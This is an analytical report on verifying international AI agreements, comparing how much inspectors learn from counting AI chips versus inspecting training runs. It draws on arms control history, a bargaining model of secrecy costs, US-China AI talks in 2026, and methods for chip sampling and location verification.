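# What states reveal when AI chips are counted and when training runs are inspected

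## Limits on chips, limits on training runs, and what must be checked

States that want to limit powerful artificial intelligence (AI) by agreement can cap either the computing hardware a state holds or the size of any single computation that produces an AI model. Inspectors can check a hardware limit by counting chips, but to check a limit on computations they have to find out what the chips did. Either way, a foreign government learns something about the inspected state's industry and armed forces, and a state that expects to reveal too much may refuse the inspectors or the whole agreement. No agreement of either kind is in force, so judgments about what states would accept rest on technical proposals, arms control experience and what governments have said in talks so far.

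### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models, such as an Nvidia data-center GPU or a Huawei Ascend. Companies link thousands of these chips into a cluster that can work on a single job, and they house one or more clusters in a data center. A workload is any job that runs on the chips. It may be training a model, using a finished model to answer users, or something that doesn't involve AI, such as a weather simulation.

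A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains an existing one further. Chips repeatedly pass text or other data through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Each arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the size of a run is its total number of FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which relates to FLOP as speed does to distance.

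*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the ingredients of AI that regulators could limit and favors chips. Datasets and algorithms take up little physical space, and electricity has many other uses, whereas AI chips are fairly specialized and fill large buildings, so inspectors can account for them with less intrusion into unrelated activities. The case for limiting the size of training runs is weaker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats size as a proxy for risk that only sometimes holds. Developers also get more out of the same number of FLOP as algorithms improve, and Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed amount of computation can serve as a barrier indefinitely, a doubt that applies equally to caps on chips and caps on runs.

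### The two caps, with numbers

A holdings cap limits how many chips, or how much combined computing power, a state may have, so it is in effect a limit on processing speed, measured in FLOP per second. A run cap limits the total FLOP that may go into any one training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, also distinguishes thresholds on processing speed from thresholds on total FLOP.

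A single proposal can set thresholds for both training runs and chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets training thresholds in FLOP, including a separate one for further training of existing models. It also defines any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-center chips) as a "covered chip cluster".

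An example shows how the two caps relate. Suppose a state has 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose they achieve 40% of their top speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. Let them all work on one training run for 100 days, at 86,400 seconds a day:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

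These are round numbers, and the 40% is an assumption. The speed is the right order of magnitude. Baker and colleagues use 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second for an H100 in a cost estimate, though the true figure depends on how precise the arithmetic has to be. The scale is, if anything, modest, since by their account frontier development was already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025 and tended to take several months.

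A count of chips gives an upper limit on the size of a training run of a given length. These 100,000 chips can perform at most 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, or about 8.6 × 10^26 at full utilisation. The limit rises with time, reaching about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP after a year at 40%. A cap on holdings therefore delays a run of a given size but does not strictly rule it out. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A tenth as many need about nine and a half months, and 1,000 chips would need close to eight years, by which time better chips and algorithms would have made the run pointless.

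The count cannot show how the state used its chips during those 100 days. It may have trained one model of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or thirty-five models of 10^25 each. It may have trained nothing and instead served customers or modeled the flow of air around a missile. An inspector with a perfect inventory could not tell these cases apart. A holdings cap would not require the inspector to do so, but a run cap of, say, 10^26 FLOP would. That is hard, because a run just over the cap would take only about 29% of the chip time, and the state could fill the rest with permitted work.

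Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together over long-distance links, and they expect a state breaking a ban to try something like this. Twenty such sites would hold the 100,000 chips in the example. Spreading chips out this way does not change the total under a holdings cap, but it means that an inspector of training runs can no longer pass over a site just because it is too small for a large run by itself.

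### Four things to establish

States may be willing to hold back their AI development only if they can see that their rivals are doing the same. To work out what this requires, Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs. The inspected state first declares which large clusters it owns and what it used them for. The inspecting state, or an international body acting for several states, then has up to four tasks.

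1. **Declared uses are true.** Say the state declares that it trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, using 20,000 of its chips for 72 days. Inspectors must establish that this computation, and not some other one, produced the model.
2. **Declared uses are permitted.** An honest declaration can still describe a forbidden run, perhaps in the hope that nobody notices. Where the only rule is a cap on size, this task comes down to comparing two numbers. Rules about dangerous abilities or prohibited training data would require tests on the model or the data.
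3. **Known chips have no undeclared uses.** The remaining 80,000 chips were doing something during those 72 days, and the 20,000 were doing something before and after.
4. **There are no hidden chips**, whether at a secret site or in an unlisted hall of a declared one.

If all four hold, every large use of AI chips in the country complies with the rules. A state needs only one gap to cheat, so Baker and colleagues judge an inspection system by its weakest task. They add that a state could combine a little unauthorized time on known chips with the use of a few hidden chips, with each violation too small to notice. To prevent this, they propose a margin, such as setting the threshold for each task at half the overall limit.

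Verifying a cap on chip holdings takes far fewer checks than the full set. Baker and colleagues conclude that the inspecting state can ask for declarations of ownership and then carry out only the search for hidden chips, because the cap does not depend on how the chips are used. That search must also catch undeclared chips at declared sites, such as when a state lists 90,000 chips at a site that holds 100,000.

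A run cap needs all four tasks, including the search for hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure in which inspectors first locate the chips, then rule out facilities that could not support a large run, and then check what the remaining ones are doing. Their main method for the last step is compute accounting, in which a state shows that its declared workloads use so much of the available chip time that too little is left for a forbidden run. Inspecting runs therefore also requires some kind of chip count.

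The declarations differ just as much. A declaration of ownership lists data centers and their chips. A declaration of use, as Baker and colleagues propose it, includes model weights, training data, records of what users asked, training code and intermediate results. They judge ownership to be less sensitive, because weights and algorithms are directly valuable to whoever obtains them, while a list of sites helps a rival mainly in choosing military targets. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite that risk. This argument relies on analogy, and no AI inspection has yet tested it. They want secured computers, not inspectors, to process the declarations of use and release little more than a verdict.

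### The claim under examination

Inspectors may learn more about a state than whether it complies, and the state may expect this extra information to harm it. The comparison suggests that states expect less of this harm when inspectors count chips than when they inspect training runs.

If run inspection were simply a count plus further questions, the claim would be true by arithmetic. Two things spoil the arithmetic. Every chip above a holdings cap is a breach, so the count may have to be finer than the one a run inspector needs, and may have to reach small or secret sites that a run inspector could leave alone. And if the secured computers work as intended, a run inspector might come away with little more than a yes or a no, which is less than a map of data centers. Whether the claim holds depends on several premises:

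- Fear of what inspectors will learn does keep states out of agreements, or makes them water down the checking.
- Inspectors can count chips while learning little beyond their number, type, place and owner, and states can bear to have those facts known.
- To establish the size of a run, inspectors need records that give away something about the model. There is a plain reason to expect this, since the FLOP in a run follow from the model's design and the amount of training data.
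- The technical means of checking such records unread are not yet good enough to close the gap.
- The rules that protect unrelated secrets during chemical, nuclear and missile inspections would suit a count of chips at least as well as an inspection of runs.
- A state can let inspectors count its military and intelligence chips without exposing the work done on them.
- Governments in fact object more to questions about use than to questions about hardware.

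Some of these premises matter more than others. If the technical means of verification work, they would remove most of the difference in how much secret information the two caps expose, however sensitive the underlying records are. If military chips can't be counted safely, a cap on chip holdings would be hard to verify, but so would a cap on training runs, which also requires ruling out hidden chips.

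### US-China talks in late 2026

The United States and China have no verified limits on AI. They held their first government-level talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and Presidents Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing in May 2026 led to a new dialogue.

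On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that he presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them. Within a week the two governments had agreed on a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue about AI, which the White House now prefers to call "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

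Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump argued that rules on AI might hold back innovation, and Xi wanted humans to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same article reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips earlier that week, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. A week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two presidents are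 due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

All of these steps fall well short of a cap on chips or on training runs. An incident channel needs no inspectors. The military understanding concerns who makes a decision, and neither counting chips nor measuring training runs would reveal a breach of it. Asia Society expects the next year or two to bring exchanges between technical experts and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms control treaty. One reason it gives is that, in both countries, the bodies that know how to evaluate advanced models are often not the ones with authority. Preparatory research has continued alongside the diplomacy. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and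 still need research and testing before the two countries could agree on arrangements.

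## When checking compliance exposes too much

The United States and China could agree on every technical detail of an inspection and still refuse it, because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspected state's secrecy cost is the harm it expects from inspectors learning this additional information.

### What counts as a secrecy cost

Suppose two teams inspect the same data center and both correctly conclude that the state has complied. The first team learns nothing else, but the second also learns the building's layout and which company rents which hall, and analysts at home later combine this with satellite pictures. The secrecy cost is the extra harm the state expects from the second team's knowledge. Facts the rival already had don't add to it. The state can overestimate this harm and keep inspectors out as a result.

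States also object to inspections for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Inspectors cost money, though *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) leaves budgets out of its theory because inspection typically costs very little compared with weapons and war. Some governments also resent foreign officials having any rights on their soil, even if those officials learn nothing. The paper's online appendix cites a 1963 paper, prepared for the US arms control agency, that separated secrecy from sovereignty in Soviet objections. The main Soviet concern was that access would help American planners choose targets. A lesser one was that inspectors would be an authority on Soviet territory that Moscow did not control.

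States also have to weigh what they give up by obeying the limit itself. Between the world wars, the great powers could not agree on limits for mechanized forces, partly because civilian vehicles convert so easily to military use. Coe and Vaynman point out that they could have banned motor vehicles altogether. Spies could probably have checked such a ban without any inspectors, but every economy would have lost its cars and trucks. A cap on AI chips is somewhat similar. Inspectors don't need to find out what the chips are doing, but the cap also restricts chips that would have done harmless commercial work, which a cap on training runs leaves alone. So even if counting chips exposes less, states may lose useful computing in exchange, a tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman say their model does not capture.

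Leaked information can do different kinds of harm. Trade secrets help foreign competitors. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) imagine inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to look for armed drones and learn the design of its advanced power systems. Military secrets show what armed forces can and cannot do. Targeting information helps an enemy choose where to strike or what to sabotage, and it can be dangerous even if the building contains no innovative technology. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments protect their military forces first and their economic power second, but note that industrial espionage also threatens security if it strengthens an adversary.

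The same fact can be sensitive for more than one reason. A data center's floor plan would interest both a company that wants to build a cheaper one and a military planner who wants to know where the power comes in. But a declared list of data centers mostly reveals targeting information, while the records of a training run mostly reveal trade secrets, and military secrets too if the armed forces use the model.

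### A floor and a ceiling

Coe and Vaynman model two states that bargain repeatedly over a dispute. The first could arm in secret. The second can tolerate this or respond with sanctions, an arms race or war, all of which waste resources. Both states could avoid this waste through a deal in which the first refrains from arming and the second makes concessions. If spies and satellites can gather enough information to police the deal from outside, the two can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the first state lets inspectors in.

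An open deal has to deter cheating. In slightly simplified notation, the condition in their Proposition 3 is:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ −k + δ × λ × G

- τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt to cheat within one period. It rises as the inspected state opens up.
- λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period.
- k is what the attempt costs.
- G is the gain from cheating: what the state would have if it succeeded, minus what it would have if the other side caught and punished it.
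- S is the surplus from the deal, or everything the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war.
- δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period compared with the present one.

The right-hand side is the incentive to cheat. It equals the chance of success times the gain, discounted because the gain comes later, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the cheating state stands to lose. The square brackets contain the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the attempt succeeds, which everyone then sees, or because it fails and inspectors detect it. If discovered, the cheating state loses its reward for complying. That reward cannot exceed S, because an inspecting state that gave away more would be better off without the deal.

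Some invented numbers show how this works. Let δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05 and S = 1. If the gain from cheating is 4, the condition becomes:

0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.33

This requires τ to be at least about 0.28. If the gain is 8, the right-hand side rises to 0.71 and τ must be at least about 0.72. This minimum, called the floor, is the least openness that makes cheating not worth the risk.

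The more the inspecting state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would rather use what it knows than keep the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses to open up that far, which puts a ceiling on openness. Formally, Coe and Vaynman add what the inspecting state could get by turning on a rival it has inspected to what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the sum is more than the two sides have to share, no division can satisfy both. Only the inspecting state's part of the sum grows with openness, so a deal can hold only up to a maximum value of τ.

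When outside intelligence is not good enough, a deal is possible only if the floor does not exceed the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling in the example is 0.5. The deal with a gain of 4 is then possible at any level from 0.28 to 0.5, but the deal with a gain of 8 is not, because any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal more than the inspected state can risk. Deals stop being possible at a gain of about 6. In the full model, the gain and the surplus can also change as a state opens up, so these numbers illustrate the logic and are not estimates.

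If inspectors learned nothing useful except whether a state was complying, there would be no ceiling on inspection. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave the inspecting state no worse off than having no deal, because it would see any arming at once and could respond just as fast as it would have without one. On this account, distrust alone cannot explain why arms control fails, because enough inspection can make up for distrust.

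The minimum monitoring needed depends on what the states are limiting. It rises when cheating is quick or when successful cheating would matter a great deal. Coe and Vaynman note that limiting a technically advanced state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, since a few hidden warheads make less difference when the state already has a hundred. By the same logic, a cap on chips that leaves both sides with large stocks should need less monitoring than a near-total ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) cites the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who defined verification as effective if it detects cheating early enough to respond before the cheat gains a strategic advantage. When a training run lasts a few months, there is little time to detect cheating and respond.

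The model represents openness as a single number. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out that real inspections differ in several ways, including how deep the access goes, who inspects, and whether visits are automatic or must be requested. Two inspections could therefore be equally likely to catch a cheat but leak very different amounts of information. Negotiators can use this to raise the ceiling without making cheating harder to detect.

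### What the historical cases show

Coe and Vaynman look for this pattern in negotiations from three periods.

**Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to what else the inspectors would have seen. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programs was also in charge of his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The United States was trying to bring him down, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials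 took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which shows that a state protecting other secrets can look guilty. The model does not account for this mistake because it assumes that each side knows the other's stakes.

Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of one. Talks on air and land forces failed. Inspections could have verified such limits, as the Allies had shown by supervising Germany's disarmament after 1919, but Britain would not accept inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that they might discover how far some stocks of war material had run down. British ministers worried that France, a friendly power, would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. States can therefore want secrecy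 to hide weakness as much as strength, and a state short of AI chips might be similarly reluctant to have them counted.

**From the missile freeze to SALT I.** In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of strategic weapons, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in comparable US plants either. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972 with no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that spy satellites made this possible. The satellites could count launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers.

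Satellites could lose track of intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, so a ban on them needed inspectors. In the first round of talks on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States eventually decided that it could not accept its own proposal. At one point the CIA recommended no inspections. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American engineers found a way to recognize a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders meanwhile came to believe that their generals were mostly hiding waste and disorganization. When the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", the politicians outvoted him. Such embarrassment hurts officials more than it hurts the state, and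 once the leaders had distinguished between the two, they expected less harm from what inspectors would see. The treaty followed in 1987.

These cases are good evidence that the mechanism exists. Officials in very different settings worried privately about what inspectors would learn, often in documents they never meant to publish. The INF case is the most persuasive because the rivals and the weapons stayed the same, but the outcome changed when the judgment about secrecy changed.

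The cases are much weaker evidence on how often secrecy decides the matter. Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in these settings make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not the share that secrecy caused. They also judge how severe the trade-off was from records of the same negotiations whose outcomes they want to explain. Other factors may also have affected those outcomes. A freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into fewer weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two INF rounds. Vaynman and Volpe later gave a different reason for the success of SALT I. By the early 1970s Soviet military missiles no longer looked like space rockets or shared their launch sites, so American analysts could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe say this had little to do with better satellites.

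Governments' public statements are also a poor guide to which inspections they consider safe. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, counting on the Soviets to refuse and look bad. Governments could do the same in talks about AI.

### Where chip halls and training runs fit

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables, distinguishability and integration, to try to predict which technologies will cause this trouble. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, based on its physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast civilian equipment converts to military use. It determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors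 are likely to see. Vaynman and Volpe applied both measures to 24 weapons technologies. Because some of these changed character over time, this gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: agreements with few information problems | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on intelligence services or restrict inspectors |
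| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The one agreement they find there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because it is separate from most other activity, so an inspector who sees everything in a nuclear power program learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

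AI chips rate poorly on what Vaynman and Volpe call distinguishability, because the same chips can serve a bank or an army. This hardly matters under a cap on chip holdings, which applies however the chips are used, and the power supply and cooling make a building full of them hard to disguise. Training runs rate worse, because inspectors have to tell them apart from permitted work on the same chips. Both rate high on integration, because companies, researchers and government agencies may all use the same data center. Anyone who walks through it therefore passes close to other people's secrets, and inspecting a training run brings an inspector even closer, because it involves the data and model design behind the run.

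On this reading, counting chips belongs with warships and aircraft in the top right corner, where states have reached agreements by restricting access, while inspecting training runs belongs in the dead zone. But unlike warships, chips are small and easy to move once they leave the hall, which makes them more like the mobile missiles of the INF talks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) does not separate the two kinds of inspection in this way and places large computing clusters as a whole between missile silos and biotechnology.

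Vaynman and Volpe did not test any of this. They excluded technologies that are only components of weapons, giving microprocessors as an example. They discuss AI only in their conclusion, where they predict that attempts to control its military uses will fail because distinguishing military from civilian systems would require access to the systems' inner workings. Caps on chips or training runs do not depend on that distinction, so the prediction does not apply directly to them. It is more relevant to inspecting training runs, which may require some of the same access. They suggest regulating how states use AI rather than what they possess, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

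### Three inspections or seven

Others argue that secrecy concerns are often a pretext for rejecting an agreement. In their view, governments find a tolerable way to check an agreement if they want one, while politicians opposed to it will find any check inadequate. They most often cite the attempt to ban all nuclear tests.

In early 1963 seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Moscow had first offered three in August 1960 but withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. At the end of 1962 Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had agreed to two to four visits.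 Kennedy replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, and added that he was not sure he fully understood why inspections gave Khrushchev such difficulty.

The West had by then greatly reduced the number of inspections it demanded. In a joint letter of April 1963, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, noted that they had started at about twenty. They thought the remaining gap should not be impossible to close, but the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and whether to settle that before or after the number. In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three. The treaty that the three powers signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

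Daley observes that governments, not seismologists, chose the numbers three and seven, each judging how much doubt it could live with. Even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about the right number, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Daley draws here on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who argues in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) that judging whether another state is cooperating is itself a political problem. In her account, states agree on verification when the important players, at home and abroad, want the accord and think workable checks will not be too burdensome. Players who do not want an accord deliberately make verification harder to design. In Daley's example from the test-ban debate, a state really could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity,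 but opponents of the ban could assume ideal conditions for the cheat and then declare any remaining risk unacceptable.

The test ban supports both schools. If spying had been Khrushchev's only concern, it is hard to see why he would accept three inspections a year but not seven. Yet the treaty exempted only the tests that needed inspectors, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says this omission opened the way to agreement. Other motives mattered too. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that Averell Harriman, the American envoy in Moscow, came to think Khrushchev wanted a treaty chiefly to isolate China.

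Coe and Vaynman respond to the domestic-politics view by arguing that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspection didn't endanger secrets, the two governments could settle that disagreement by adopting whatever level of monitoring satisfied the most suspicious faction. The disagreement persists because that level of monitoring would expose too much.

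This is effective against sincere skeptics, but less so against the people Gallagher has in mind, who oppose the agreement itself and would look for a new objection once inspectors had met the old one. But when checks would expose real secrets, these opponents gain their best argument, because they can demand stricter checks knowing that the other side, or their own armed forces, will refuse them. The two explanations therefore conflict less than they seem to, and Gallagher too counts the pressure to spy among the reasons verification talks fail.

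Daley describes a feedback loop between fear of spying and doubt about compliance. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. Each state fears spying, so it restricts what monitors may see. This leaves doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. AI speeds up the loop because better analysis helps monitors catch a forbidden run but also lets them learn more from innocuous records, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, domestic opponents raise the floor, the least access needed to verify compliance, while better analysis lowers the ceiling, the most access a state can safely allow. Daley concludes that a more technically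 capable monitor can leave less room for a deal.

The argument for the loop comes from nuclear history, not from observations of AI. The loop also depends on monitors learning things they don't need. Daley mainly proposes building monitoring channels that separate the compliance verdict from all other information and let the inspected state check what passed through them, though he calls it a conjecture that this can work against a determined government.

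## What a count of AI chips reveals

In a chip count, the inspected state lists its chips and inspectors check that the list is accurate. Inspectors don't need to know what any chip has computed, but they do need to enter the building. To enforce a cap on holdings, they have to see much more of the building than the racks they are counting.

### From the list to the site visit

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) details such a count as an illustration, not a policy proposal, mainly by adapting methods from nuclear inspections. Under the imagined treaty, each state gives an international body the technical specifications, location and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip on its territory. The state also lists the machines that make chips. It may keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, warehouses and scrapping plants, or for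 a limited time in transit between them. A data-center chip anywhere else violates the treaty, regardless of how it is used.

A registry keeps the list current as owners report sales and moves. Starting one would be hard. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that millions of AI chips already existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would reconstruct the record from several years of sales by chip and server makers, and use electricity data to find buildings missing from those records. Baker and colleagues think a state could declare its clusters without listing every chip. This would reveal a little less, but inspectors would have no list to check individual chips against.

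*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an inspection visit. The paper is about American export controls, but most of the steps would also work under a treaty. Before inspectors arrive, the operator sends them an inventory with serial numbers, a floor plan or map of the racks, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will accompany them. On site, the inspectors choose chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the inventory and photograph what they find.

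Inspectors also have to watch for fakes. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme replaced the missing servers with dummies that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works, and suggest that a chip could prove its identity cryptographically once switched on. These checks go beyond reading labels but still reveal nothing about the owner's models.

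### Why 300 chips can be enough

Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly sent 1,000 of them elsewhere. A chip that inspectors choose at random from the list is present with probability 0.99. The chance that 300 such chips are all present is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Inspectors can count chips without opening any software. The number of random checks they need depends mostly on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. If 10% are missing, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.1% are missing, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks.

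Small gaps in large stocks are therefore hard to find. In a national stock of three million chips, 1% is 30,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months at the speed assumed earlier. Inspectors would need about 9,000 checks to catch a gap of 1,000 chips in that stock. Negotiators would have to decide how small a diversion is worth catching. A diversion of 1,000 chips may not be, because those chips would need close to eight years to complete the same run.

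Honest operators will have mismatches in their records too. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. If an operator failed to record a year of such replacements, 300 random checks would find at least one mismatch about 74% of the time. A single mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove cheating.

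Drawing numbers from the list can only reveal chips that have left. Under a cap on holdings, a state can cheat more directly by using chips that were never on the list. To find those, inspectors have to choose racks on the floor and check that the chips in them are on the list. The same arithmetic applies if the state has mixed extra chips in among the declared ones, but it doesn't help if the extra chips are in a locked room. Baker therefore proposes that inspectors look into rooms that supposedly hold no servers, compare the building with its plans, and watch the exits in case staff move equipment out ahead of them. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program in buildings next to the ones it had declared.

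### Between visits, and before the chips arrive

Inspectors could start visiting data centers now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits take a lot of labor and leave long gaps. Seals and cameras can cover some of that time. A seal on a chip or server case reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it. Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera within view of another. Because AI can fake live video, they would also have inspectors ask staff to do something unscripted, such as hold up a code. Cameras record whatever passes in front of them, including people. Baker notes that some nuclear agreements have limited this by barring cameras from transmitting live pictures.

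Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that needs no visit. The inspecting side picks a serial number at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby embassy or consulate, which examines and returns it. The deadline makes it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time. The inspecting side doesn't see the data center, but it does handle the chip, which matters if the chip's design is secret.

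New chips are easier to track than old ones because, according to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Baker suggests putting instruments on the production machines, checking what materials the factory buys and monitoring its gates. Cameras and satellite positioning would then track shipments to the data center, and inspectors would later watch old chips being scrapped. Including human sources, Baker counts at least five layers of defense against a serious attempt to possess and use many chips at undeclared sites. Much of this shows the inspecting state how many chips its rival makes.

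### Chips that report their own position

On-chip location checks could replace some visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Each server's timing puts the chip within a circle around that server, and with several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this overlap to rule out false locations, without establishing the chip's exact location.

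A cheating owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private lines can also make it seem closer if the servers assume the slower speeds of the public internet. A distance limit based only on the speed of light would prevent this second trick, but it would leave a larger area where the chip could be.

The server must also identify which chip is replying. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which each chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has. If the owner extracts the key, a decoy can reply from the declared site while the real chip runs elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its current protections to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip.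 The owner has that access, and under a treaty the owner may be a government with ion beams and laser microscopes.

Tee and Happel would identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key. They ran a program whose parallel parts race one another and finish in an order that differs from chip to chip. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. They don't yet know whether this works for larger numbers of chips or as chips age and change temperature. The length of each run also makes it hard to check a chip's location by how quickly it responds. A run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 km.

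These location checks reveal less about a site than a visit does, because nobody enters and the checks usually give only an approximate position. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that works out its own position and reports only that it is in an allowed area, although a server very close by could locate it quite precisely. But the checks work only for chips that are switched on and connected to a network, so they miss chips in warehouses and in transit. They also can't detect a chip that was never registered.

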